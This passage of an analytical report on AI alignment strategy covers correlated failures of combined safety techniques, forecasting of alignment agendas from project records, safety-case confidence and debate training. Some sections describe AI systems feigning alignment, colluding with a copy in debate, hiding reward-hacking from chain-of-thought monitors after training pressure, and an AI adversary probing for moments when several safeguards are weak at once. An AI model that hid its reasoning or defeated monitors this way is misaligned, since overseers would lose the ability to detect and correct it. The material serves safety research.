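Dangerous generalisation affects six of the seven techniques, more than any other condition does. One form of it is goal misgeneralisation, which more training of the same sort might not reveal. Scientist AI is counted as the exception because it is supposed to have no goals that could go wrong. It may not deserve that exemption, since it would still have to estimate harm accurately in situations unlike its training data. An error there would also be a failure of generalisation, though not one caused by bad intentions.

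Dung and Mai's table and text disagree in places. The table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they accept that AI systems working on separate subtasks might deceive people or collude. Correcting the table would raise the technique's number of failure conditions from two to four. This would weaken their case for the technique, which they recommend along with Scientist AI because the two have the fewest failure conditions. They also list capability jumps as a failure condition of Scientist AI in the text but mark them as unclear in the table.

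Dung and Mai caution that their conclusions rest on only a sample of techniques and conditions. Their table also shows whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely that is. Two techniques exposed to the same condition may still fail on different occasions, as the programs with the cosine mistake usually did. The table is most useful for finding combinations worth testing and for helping developers avoid counting three similar techniques as three independent defences.

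### Debate with representation engineering

Dung and Mai suggest that debate and representation engineering together would prevent almost every failure on their list, since only dangerous generalisation threatens both. A model that was only pretending to be aligned could fool representation engineering, but debate might expose it. Unlike debate, representation engineering does not need honest debaters or a human who can follow the argument.

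In their discussion, they describe representation engineering as exposed to deception but not to collusion, emergent misalignment, difficult evaluation or dangerous generalisation. Their table and detailed analysis add dangerous generalisation, because training a model on signals from its own internal activity might teach it to deceive more effectively. That is a good reason to use the more cautious assessment.

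Even then, the combination is redundant only if either technique would be enough when the other failed. That is doubtful because they do different jobs. Debate helps a person judge whether an answer is right, whereas representation engineering strengthens or weakens a tendency such as honesty. Representation engineering avoids the problem of difficult evaluation because it does not evaluate work. If a task became too complex for the human judge, it would have to make the model so dependable that nobody needed to check its answers. A developer might therefore need both techniques to work, which would make the plan conjunctive.

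One condition can also lead to another. A model that was pretending to be aligned might have a reason to collude with its opponent in a debate, especially if the opponent was a copy with the same aims. Both techniques would then fail, representation engineering because of the pretence and debate because of the collusion, even though the table lists neither weakness as shared by the two.

The techniques also have to be compatible, and debate does not obviously fit into the usual training sequence. Dung and Mai recommend studying how to fit it in and whether a small amount of debate would be enough. They acknowledge that debate may not work in practice. A backup also cannot compensate for high cost, because a developer who wants both techniques has to pay for both.

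The suggestion is still worth testing. Researchers could plant several kinds of fault in a model and measure how often debate and representation engineering miss them, separately and together. If each technique caught most of the faults the other missed, that would be much better evidence than the table.

### Safeguards against an intelligent adversary

The failures discussed so far have been accidental, and engineers usually assume accidental failures when they think about defence in depth. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards for robots to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only if the holes line up.

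An intelligent adversary, such as a criminal or the AI system itself, could make two safeguards with unrelated weaknesses fail together by searching for an occasion when both are weak. In the beta-factor model, the adversary is the shared cause, and β grows with its abilities and its knowledge of the safeguards. If the AI system is much more capable than the people who designed its safeguards, variety among those safeguards may not help much.

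This is a strong objection to multiplying failure rates measured on ordinary inputs, but a weaker one to using several safeguards, for three reasons.

An adversary that has to search for a weakness may reveal itself. If a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all of ten attempts is about 11%. This helps only if the developer investigates the first alarm, and it helps less if the adversary needs fewer attempts.

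Some safeguards also do not require anyone to recognise bad intentions. If an agent has no access to a database, it cannot misuse the data there, however convincing its explanations are. Google DeepMind's plan includes such limits in its second line of defence. A more capable system might find flaws in the limits, but that is a different task from persuading a monitor.

Finally, developers can treat disagreement as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any difference between their results turned the lights red. An adversary would have to mislead both programs in the same way. This design needs a safe state to fall back on. Stopping a train is usually safe, and so is halting most AI agents. But frequent false alarms would tempt a company to turn the system off.

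None of these replies guarantees safety against an arbitrarily capable system, but they do suggest testing safeguards by having skilled people, helped by AI, try to defeat them all together and counting how often they succeed. The result is good evidence about adversaries about as capable as the testers. That evidence weakens as the gap between the testers and the system grows, which is another reason to repeat the test with each new model.

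### When training on a monitor blinds it

Dung and Mai worried that using representation engineering to reduce deception might make deception harder to find. Google has seen something similar happen to a model's written reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026), so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

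Features of the model's solutions that go with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. The penalty had made the model's behaviour look better while a monitor reading its reasoning was becoming less able to detect the shortcuts.

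Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't used for any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the direction of the effect is more important. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

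An earlier OpenAI experiment, *CoT Monitoring*, shows why developers might be tempted to deliberately train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning. GPT-4o could detect cheating by a stronger model, o3-mini, far more effectively by reading its reasoning than by watching only its actions and outputs. When the researchers added such a monitor to the training reward, light training produced agents that were more capable and better aligned. With heavier training, the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

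A developer therefore has to choose between using a monitor to improve the model and keeping it as an independent check. The developer can reserve some monitors for testing and never train on their results. But Google's penalty reached the reasoning by mistake, so someone also has to check that the training process follows this policy, for example by comparing what a model does with what it writes as training continues.

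### How often combined defences conflict

Some researchers have looked for interference systematically, although mostly between defences against narrower problems than misalignment. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) tested 30 previously untried pairs of defences on small models that classified pictures of clothes or faces. A pair counted as conflicting if either defence did worse than it had alone on either set of pictures. Eight pairs conflicted, and adjusting the settings resolved only one conflict. The paper also reports results for eight more pairs from earlier work by other researchers, three of which conflicted.

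Five of the eight new conflicts arose because defences that remove hidden responses planted by attackers may also remove a model's watermark. The watermark is an unusual response to marked pictures, which the owner plants to help prove later that the model is theirs. In one test on pictures of clothing, the model's recognition of its watermark fell from 99.9% to about 10%.

Other conflicts were harder to foresee. Duddu and colleagues trained a model to resist pictures that someone had altered to fool it. They then pruned the model, deleting some of its parameters to remove hidden responses. Its accuracy on altered pictures of clothes fell from 77% to 46%, and on altered faces from 37% to zero. They suspect that the two defences depended on some of the same parameters.

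Testing every combination takes a lot of resources, so Duddu and colleagues designed a checklist to predict conflicts. It predicts a conflict if a later defence removes something that an earlier one uses, or overwrites the earlier one's changes. The checklist was right for 27 of the 30 pairs, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that defences conflict only if they apply at the same stage of development. However, the checklist missed three of the eight actual conflicts, and in a safety case a missed conflict is more dangerous than a false alarm. The checklist can help a developer reject bad combinations early, but it cannot replace the tests.

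Duddu and colleagues left out ten pairs in which both defences change the training process. This is a serious omission for alignment, because RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training all change that process.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, come closer to that case. They applied two defences, one after the other, to each of six language models with between one and eight billion parameters. Each defence aimed to reduce harmful answers, leaks of private information or stereotypes. They found conflicts in 57 of 144 combinations, meaning that the second defence reduced its target risk while the risk that the first had reduced rose again.

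The count includes very small increases, so the size of each one is important. Meng and colleagues measured how much of the first defence's benefit disappeared:

share lost = (risk after both − risk after the first) / (risk before either − risk after the first)

By this measure, the second defence cancelled more than a tenth of the first one's benefit in 31 of the 144 combinations. In many others it made the first defence stronger. Each combination had only one training run, so the counts are not reliable estimates of how often conflicts occur.

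The same two defences could conflict in one model and reinforce each other in another. One pair started with preference training, which, like RLHF, trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers, and then made the model forget certain private data. In the smaller Llama model, preference training lowered the rate of harmful answers to 46.7%, but the forgetting step raised it to 51.0%, cancelling 23% of the benefit. In the smaller Gemma model, the forgetting step cancelled 70% of the benefit. But in the larger Gemma model, it reduced the rate further, from 26.7% to 14.4%.

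The order of training could also matter. In the smaller Llama model, another method of forgetting weakened the earlier preference training, but preference training slightly improved the protection of private data when it came second. In all six models, a form of adversarial training against harmful answers undid part of the earlier training against stereotypes, with losses between 19% and 72%.

Meng and colleagues traced some of the conflicts to the models' internal activity. The first defence had shifted this activity in a direction that reduced a risk, and the second shifted it back. They then added a penalty to the second round of training for reversing the first shift. In six conflicting combinations, this preserved more of the first defence's benefit while the second still achieved its own aim. Developers who find such conflicts may therefore be able to repair some of them without giving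 up either defence.

To find shared failures and conflicts between defences, a developer has to repeat each earlier defence's test whenever it adds a new one. Adding ten defences one at a time therefore requires 45 retests, and the results from one model may not hold for the next. A schedule that allows time only for building the defences will be too short.

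## Forecasting from the record of similar projects

### Inside and outside views

People usually estimate how long a project will take by listing its tasks and imagining how each will go, which is called the inside view. A forecaster taking the outside view sets those details aside and looks at how similar projects turned out. The distinction comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who thought that neglecting the record of similar cases might be the largest source of error in forecasting.

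Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team he belonged to that was writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members each wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and these ranged from 18 to 30 months. One of them then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

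The expert knew this record when he wrote down his first estimate, but he hadn't thought to use it. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate costs, times and risks the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg adds another explanation for bad forecasts, strategic misrepresentation, in which people deliberately give low estimates to win approval or money. A research group competing for funding could underestimate for either reason.

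### Choosing a class and adjusting the estimate

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough that its projects resemble the new one. The forecaster then works out how often those projects overran and by how much, and uses that distribution to adjust the new project's estimate.

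The reference class for British roads consisted of 172 finished projects, 80% of which overran their budgets by no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should therefore add 32% to the estimate, so £100 million becomes £132 million. For an even chance, the planner adds 15%. For rail, the planner adds 57% for an 80% chance and 40% for an even chance.

Reviewers first applied these figures in 2004, to a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for risks, bringing the total to about £320 million. The reviewers used the record of rail projects to calculate that the promoters needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

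Planners can justify a smaller addition only if they have evidence that they estimate better than the people who planned the earlier projects. Confidence in the team is not enough, since many earlier planners were presumably confident too.

### The record of large projects

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the estimated and actual costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types. The estimates date from the final decision to invest, and the comparison excludes inflation.

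| Type of project | Number | Mean cost overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

The true figures may be worse, because organisations that keep good records and share them probably also manage their projects better. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the differences between project types mainly by modularity. Solar farm builders install the same standard unit thousands of times, whereas most nuclear plants are made to order. Alignment agendas are more like nuclear plants in this respect.

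IT projects had a higher mean cost overrun than aerospace projects because a few went far over budget, even though a much smaller share of IT projects overran by more than half. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found that the median IT project cost what its planners had estimated, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate. About one project in ten cost more than double its estimate. The most extreme overrun was on a small software job budgeted at $1,500, which cost $425,000.

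Among the projects that cost more than double, the overruns roughly followed a power law:

P(cost is more than x times the estimate) = (x / 2)^(−1.3), for x above 2

By this formula, 41% of these projects cost more than four times their estimates, and 41% of that group cost more than eight times. Such extreme overruns would be far rarer under a normal distribution. The average overrun in a small sample is therefore unreliable, because it depends heavily on whether the sample includes an extreme overrun. According to *Rethinking Digitalization and Climate* (2024), almost one in five digital projects overran by at least 50%, and those projects overran by 447% on average.

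Very large overruns in IT projects may happen because the components depend on one another. In a computer simulation by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, a problem in one component could set off a chain of problems in others and produce such overruns. The simulation doesn't establish that this is what happened in the real cases.

Cost is also only one measure of success. In a summary of their book for the Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that about 48% of big projects finish within budget, 8.5% finish within budget and on time, and 0.5% do both and deliver the expected benefits. Meeting all three conditions is a strict standard, since a project fails it by falling slightly short on any one. But delivering the benefits matters most for alignment, because a safety technique that doesn't work is no use even if it arrives on time.

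### Does the method improve forecasts?

Britain began requiring reference class forecasts for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that the average overrun fell from 38% before the change to 5% afterwards. Of the 39 later British projects, 62% stayed within budget, although planners had aimed for only 50%. Planners in the United States used a different method and aimed for 70%, but 53% of their projects stayed within budget.

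The improvement is partly automatic, because a larger budget reduces the overrun even if the project costs the same. The 38% also came from an older study of large public projects in general, while Park's later projects were all in transport. Individual results after the change still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so the method seems to have corrected the average error without making any single project easy to predict.

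*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers and found generally favourable results, with exceptions. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested the method and found that it predicted cost and time better than two common alternatives, though Cantarelli and colleagues note that it did so only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. A case study of a large Danish public project found no improvement. An earlier review found no statistically validated tests outside engineering, a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the method to scientific research.

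A cautious forecast can also stop good projects. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, reference class forecasting would have prevented some bad investments but also ruled out some worthwhile ones, with no overall economic gain.

### The dispute over overruns

The engineering researcher Peter Love has been the most persistent critic of this work. In *Debunking ‘fake news’ in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked an influential 2002 study that blamed delusion and deception for overruns in transport projects. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy came from flaws in how researchers had gathered and analysed the data.

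Much of the disagreement is about where to start measuring. In their reply, *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) defend starting from the decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who approved a project had accurate information. Their critics prefer to start from the later signing of the main contract, which usually gives smaller overruns. Both choices are reasonable for different purposes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found overruns in 86% of transport projects, and they note that Love's own study of 58 Australian projects found them in 95%, even though it measured from the contract.

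Other records are much better. In *The cost performance of transportation projects* (2019), Love, Sing and colleagues examined about $14 billion worth of projects in Hong Kong and found that 47% deviated from the approved budget, and that planners had sometimes overestimated the cost. Chapman found that Swedish road projects typically overran by only 2.7%. These results are good evidence against a universal bias towards optimism, but they do not refute reference class forecasting, since a planner in Sweden could use the Swedish record.

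An independent estimator could avoid many overruns if they come mainly from optimism, but better judgement will help less if they come from complexity and surprises, as Love and his co-authors argue. Critics also object that we can use past projects to estimate how often known kinds of trouble occur, but not how likely a new kind is, and this objection is stronger for alignment than for roads.

Sponsors can also game the method by submitting a lower first estimate if they know that a reviewer will add 50%. A reviewer of alignment agendas should therefore keep a record of each group's original dates and compare them with what happened.

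### Waiting for the last component

These figures describe single projects, but a conjunctive plan needs several to finish. Suppose five teams work in parallel on five components, and each has an even chance of finishing within two years. The plan is late if any team is late, however early the others finish. If the teams' delays are independent, the chance that all five finish on time is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

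If F(t) is the chance that one component is ready by time t, the chance that all n are ready is F(t)ⁿ. For five components to have an even chance of all being ready, each needs an 87% chance, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) reports that delays in construction tasks roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are very large. Suppose the time to finish a component is also lognormal, with a median of 24 months and one component in six taking more than about 40. The median time until all five are ready is then 42 months. Even if every component's estimate is correct, a plan based on the 24-month median is a year and a half too short, before counting the time needed to join the components. This calculation assumes the delays are independent, and the wait would be shorter if they had shared causes.

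### Finishing before a deadline set by AI progress

A forecaster can use the record of overruns to estimate whether a plan will be ready before the AI it is meant for. Google DeepMind's plan allows for powerful AI by 2030. If such AI arrives at the end of that year, a component that is started now and planned to take two years can take up to twice as long and still be ready in time.

In the data behind *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), 20% of projects took more than twice as long as planned. At that rate, each component of an agenda has an 80% chance of being finished within twice its planned time, and five independent components have a 33% chance of all being finished within twice theirs.

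Nobody knows the deadline, so the forecaster should also allow for different dates. In the next table, only the 80% comes from data, and the other inputs are made up.

| Powerful AI arrives in | Chance of this | One component is ready | All five are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 4 years | 50% | 80% | 33% |
| 8 years | 25% | 98% | 90% |

Weighting the last column by the chance of each date gives an overall chance of 39%. More than half of that comes from the slowest case, which has only a one in four chance of happening. A group that adopts this plan is therefore betting largely on slow AI progress. If it could manage with three components, the overall chance would rise to 50%.

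These calculations assume that every component works eventually. Most records of overruns have the same limitation, because they leave out cancelled projects.

### Drug development, where most projects fail

Drug companies keep unusually good records of failure. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe for people. Phase II trials test for signs that it works in patients, and Phase III trials test whether it works in larger groups. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug. The industry association BIO and two partners followed 7,455 development programmes between 2006 and 2015, and *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes the results.

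| Stage | Share that pass | Share of the original candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Phase II | 30.7% | 19.4% |
| Phase III | 58.1% | 11.3% |
| Approval | 85.3% | 9.6% |

Each rate is a conditional probability that covers only the drugs that reached that stage, so analysts can multiply the rates. Success also varies by field. In psychiatry, only 24% of drugs pass Phase II and 6.2% reach approval. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warn that earlier estimates used small samples from industry databases. Their own estimates, from more than 21,000 compounds, differ from the earlier ones in several cases.

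Many drugs fail late, after encouraging results in smaller trials. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* cites a review of 640 Phase III trials of new treatments, in which 54% failed. In 57% of the failures, the treatment did not work well enough. Something similar happened in alignment research, where Claude's improvements to weak-to-strong training disappeared in production.

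Drug combinations may be an even better comparison for a plan with several components, but the approval rate estimated in *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)* is too uncertain to show whether combining drugs makes success more or less likely. The paper followed 113 combinations from early trials and estimated that 12.4% would reach approval, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 25.5%. Only two had been approved at the time of the estimate.

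### Which class fits alignment research?

Fusion engineers face a similar problem, because nobody has finished a commercial fusion power plant. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), they use a mixed class of similarly new and complex projects, including nuclear fission, large physics laboratories, space missions and major transport schemes. Someone assessing an alignment agenda could do the same, but each possible class resembles only part of the work.

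Weapons and space programmes also join new technologies into one system, and those that start with immature technologies tend to run late. Weapons must work against an opponent as well. However, many of these programmes' delays come from manufacturing, which alignment researchers do not have to do.

Software projects are closer to the daily work of alignment researchers, who write code and can quickly test and change it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of 106 software projects in which the average project took twice as long as planned. But most IT projects use methods that already work somewhere else, so an alignment technique is probably more likely to fail altogether than their record suggests.

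Drug developers, like alignment researchers, try to change a system they only partly understand, and they often find that early success does not last. Drug trials take years, partly because patients need time to respond, whereas alignment researchers can test a model thousands of times in a day.

Mathematics is the natural comparison for a plan that needs a new theorem. Mathematicians rarely promise a date, so there is no record of overruns, but the list of 23 unsolved problems that David Hilbert published in 1900 shows how varied the results can be. Max Dehn solved the third almost at once. The tenth was to find a general method of deciding whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. A safety plan could likewise depend on a theorem that turns out to be false.

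The choice of reference class can greatly change the forecast. Suppose a plan needs five independent components, and each can take 50% longer than planned and still meet the deadline. The first three rows of the table use cost overruns as a rough proxy for delays, because the two tend to occur together. The drug rows show only the chance of eventual approval.

| Class used for each component | One component succeeds | All five succeed |
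|---|---|---|
| IT | 82% | 36% |
| Defence | 80% | 33% |
| Aerospace | 58% | 6% |
| Drugs entering Phase III | 50% | 3% |
| Drugs entering Phase II | 15% | About 1 in 12,000 |

The last row is too pessimistic for most agendas, because a drug candidate is more like a single method than a whole component. If interpretability researchers have ten methods for finding hidden aims, they need only one to work. Ten independent drug candidates entering Phase I have a 64% chance of producing at least one approved drug. Five components with those odds have a 10% chance of all succeeding, or less if the methods within a component share a weakness.

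It also makes sense to use more than one class, because drug development is a better guide to whether an untested technique will work at all, while software or aerospace is a better guide to how late it will be if it does. The assessor can multiply the chance that the technique works by the chance that, if it works, it will be ready in time. For a component that already works on current models, the software record may be enough. If an agenda looks worth funding only when compared with software projects, its supporters should explain why its components are so unlikely to fail outright.

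### When AI does much of the research

All these records come from work done mainly by people. If AI systems do most of the research, the durations of past projects may become useless for forecasting, particularly where a computer can check the results. An AI system can then attempt a proof or a program thousands of times without waiting for a person to judge each attempt.

AI will speed up some of the work less than the rest. Suppose a component takes 24 months, six of which are spent on long training runs, outside reviews and decisions by managers. If AI makes the other 18 months of work ten times faster, the component still takes nearly eight months, about a third of the original time.

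If AI also speeds up work on capabilities, the deadline comes sooner. In the earlier example, each component had a planned time of two years and a deadline in four. If AI cuts the planned time to one year and the deadline to two, each component still has twice its planned time, and its chance of being ready stays at 80%. But if the deadline also falls to one year, there is no room for delay. On the made-up figures, each component then has a 30% chance of being ready, and all five together have a 0.2% chance. The chance of success therefore depends on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capabilities work.

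Relative overruns from past projects may stay useful for forecasting longer than the durations of those projects. IT projects showed no significant change in cost overruns between 2002 and 2014, although the technology changed a great deal. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in the accuracy of transport cost forecasts over 70 years, despite better data and models. This may be because planners become more ambitious when their tools improve. It is unclear whether the pattern would continue if AI systems also made the plans.

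The best remedy is to build a new reference class from safety projects in which AI did most of the work. Researchers would have to record their expected completion dates before starting and include the projects they abandoned. Anthropic's early completion of its jailbreak-finding goal could be one entry, but a class made up only of announced successes would be misleading.

A forecaster can keep using the old record while the new one is small. Cantarelli and colleagues describe methods that start with a reference class and update it with newer evidence. For example, a forecaster could count the old 80% as ten past components, eight of them on time. If the next ten AI-led components were all on time, the estimate would rise to 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the chance that all five components of a plan would be on time would rise from 33% to 59%. If only five of the ten were on time, the estimate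 would fall to 65% and the plan's chance to 12%. The less the new research resembles the old, the fewer past components the old record should count for, and the faster new results should change the forecast.

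## Safety cases as chains of claims, and the one built on debate

A developer who has finished every component still has to show that the resulting system is safe. A safety case does this by splitting that claim into narrower ones until each can be supported with evidence. If the argument needs all the narrower claims to be true, it has the same structure as a plan that needs every component to work, and small doubts about the parts can add up to a large doubt about the whole.

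### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The top is a claim, such as "releasing this model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks". Sub-claims branch out below it, and each branch ends in evidence, such as a test result, a proof or a survey of experts. Each join is an argument that the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one. That argument usually depends on a side-claim, for example that the sub-claims cover every kind of attack. If the side-claim is false, the argument fails even when all the evidence is good.

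In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, reviewers check the logic of the tree before anyone estimates confidence in it. They look for defeaters and investigate them. They can drop a defeater if they refute it, but if they confirm it, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Until they resolve the defeater, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported, however strong the rest of the tree is. The developer may accept a minor remaining doubt, but only after assessing the risk.

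Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this method to a template for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. They recommend that people outside the developer's team, and then people outside the company, explicitly try to break the argument. The developer's and reviewers' biases then partly cancel out, like those of opposing lawyers. The paper mentions a missile defence system whose external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch.

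### Carrying confidence up the tree

One part of the template deals with new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. The developer claims instead that it would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues gave the three sub-claims illustrative confidence levels:

| Sub-claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 |
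| Staff update the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 |
| The company takes the model offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false | 0.8 |

Suppose the claims that link the evidence and the sub-claims to the conclusion are certain. Assurance 2.0 then offers two ways to calculate confidence in the seven-day claim. The product method multiplies the three figures:

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43

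The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 1:

1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.30

Summing the doubts gives the same lower limit as it does for the components of a plan. This limit holds however the sub-claims depend on one another, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as one of its assumptions. Confidence in the seven-day claim can't exceed confidence in its weakest sub-claim, so it lies between 0.30 and 0.60. It is probably above 0.43, because the same team and budget may support all three steps.

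The paper's own calculation also includes uncertainty about the four linking claims, one for each piece of evidence and one for the join. This reduces the results to 0.2 for the product and 0 for the sum of doubts.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how confident a developer must be in each of the seven elements to be 95% confident in this fragment. If the confidence in each element is p, the product method requires p⁷ = 0.95 and the sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95. Both give about 99.3%. They doubt that anyone could justify such a figure for claims about future attacks, and this fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

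They caution that the result depends on the structure of the argument. A claim supported by several lines of evidence doesn't need all of them to hold. If the company had a second way of detecting attacks, also with a confidence of 0.6 and independent of the first, the chance that at least one works would be 0.84, and the product for the fragment would rise from 0.43 to 0.60.

Confidence in an argument is also separate from the level of risk the argument claims, and when that level is very small, the chance that the argument is wrong can matter far more. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to the reliability of a forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times out of 20. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues used a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million as an illustrative limit. Suppose a safety case concludes that a system meets this limit, but there is a 5% chance that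 the argument is wrong. If the yearly risk in that event is only 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is still about 1 in 20,000, or 500 times the limit.

### The dispute over putting numbers on arguments

In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They found that supporters of a method usually presented an example where it gave a plausible answer, but rarely tested it in experiments or against historical cases. They showed that the methods could give implausible answers in other cases. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

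The product method can penalize an author for spelling out the steps of an argument. Suppose a careful author divides an argument into ten steps and has 97% confidence in each, while a careless author makes the same argument in one vague step with 85% confidence. The careful version scores 0.74 and the careless one 0.85. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result to correct for this, but Barrett and colleagues note that such adjustments are subjective and hard for others to reproduce.

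The original estimates are subjective too. Barrett and colleagues tried having several language models play a panel of experts, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but repeating it can't correct an error that all the models share.

Defenders of numbers can reply that Assurance 2.0 requires reviewers to check the logic first, so the probabilities don't have to detect bad logic. Estimates can also show where more work would help. In the fragment above, raising the detection claim from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the product to 0.65, while making the staff's update certain would raise it only to 0.48. Detection would stay the priority even if the estimates were fairly inaccurate. Barrett and colleagues suggest investigating defeaters in an order based on how likely each is to stand, how much damage it would do and how much work it would take to settle. This resembles the rule for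 deciding which component of a plan to test first.

Avoiding numbers doesn't remove the problem either, because a reader who sees ten claims described as "likely" still has to combine them, and people tend to overestimate the chance that all of them are true. But Bloomfield and Rushby advise caution with absolute figures and recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems. The numbers are therefore useful for finding the weak parts of an argument, but much less reliable for deciding whether a dangerous system is safe enough to release.

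### How debate training works

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. The developer makes two copies of a model pretrained on a large amount of text and trains them against each other with reinforcement learning. People can't judge every training debate, so in the plan by Buhl and colleagues, another AI model imitates human judges and decides most of the debates.

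In a debate over a hard question, one debater breaks a conclusion into sub-claims and the other picks one to dispute. They break that one down in turn, until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to decide. If every claim depends on three others and the debate goes ten levels deep, the full argument has 59,049 claims at the bottom level, but the judge looks at only one. A false conclusion must depend on a mistake somewhere below it. A skilled opponent can follow that mistake down to a claim where the judge will see it, so lying should be a losing strategy.

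Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by playing differently. If honesty is the best strategy for both, training that reaches the equilibrium should produce honest debaters. Early theory was encouraging, showing that a judge with limited time can correctly settle any question in a class called NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power and the protocol allows cross-examination. NEXP includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to check directly.

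### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, and experiments with people revealed how a dishonest debater could exploit this. Suppose a debater supports a false conclusion with 100 sub-claims, one of which is flawed, and neither side has enough computing power to find it. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but have only a 1 in 100 chance of disputing the flawed sub-claim. Beth Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. It is a serious problem for debate because the dishonest side can build such an argument easily, and refuting it may be practically impossible.

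Buhl and colleagues base their plan on a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate. One debater, Alice, breaks the conclusion into sub-claims, and the other, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Bob no longer has to find the mistake. In the example, he could give each of the 100 sub-claims a probability of 99%. If he treated them as independent, the probability that all were true would be only 37%, so Alice would not have established her conclusion.

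The same example shows a drawback of this solution. If Bob had given each sub-claim 99.9%, the combined chance would have been 90%, so a tiny change in his estimates would have reversed the verdict. The protocol therefore needs questions to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. When a question isn't stable, the protocol returns no answer.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the protocol in June 2025. They proved that, under stability assumptions, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. This was progress on a problem open since 2020. The proof shows that a good strategy exists, but ordinary training may not find it.

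### What experiments on debate have found

In most of the successful debate experiments, the debaters could read a long passage and the judge could not. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about such passages. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer, which might be wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, up from 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

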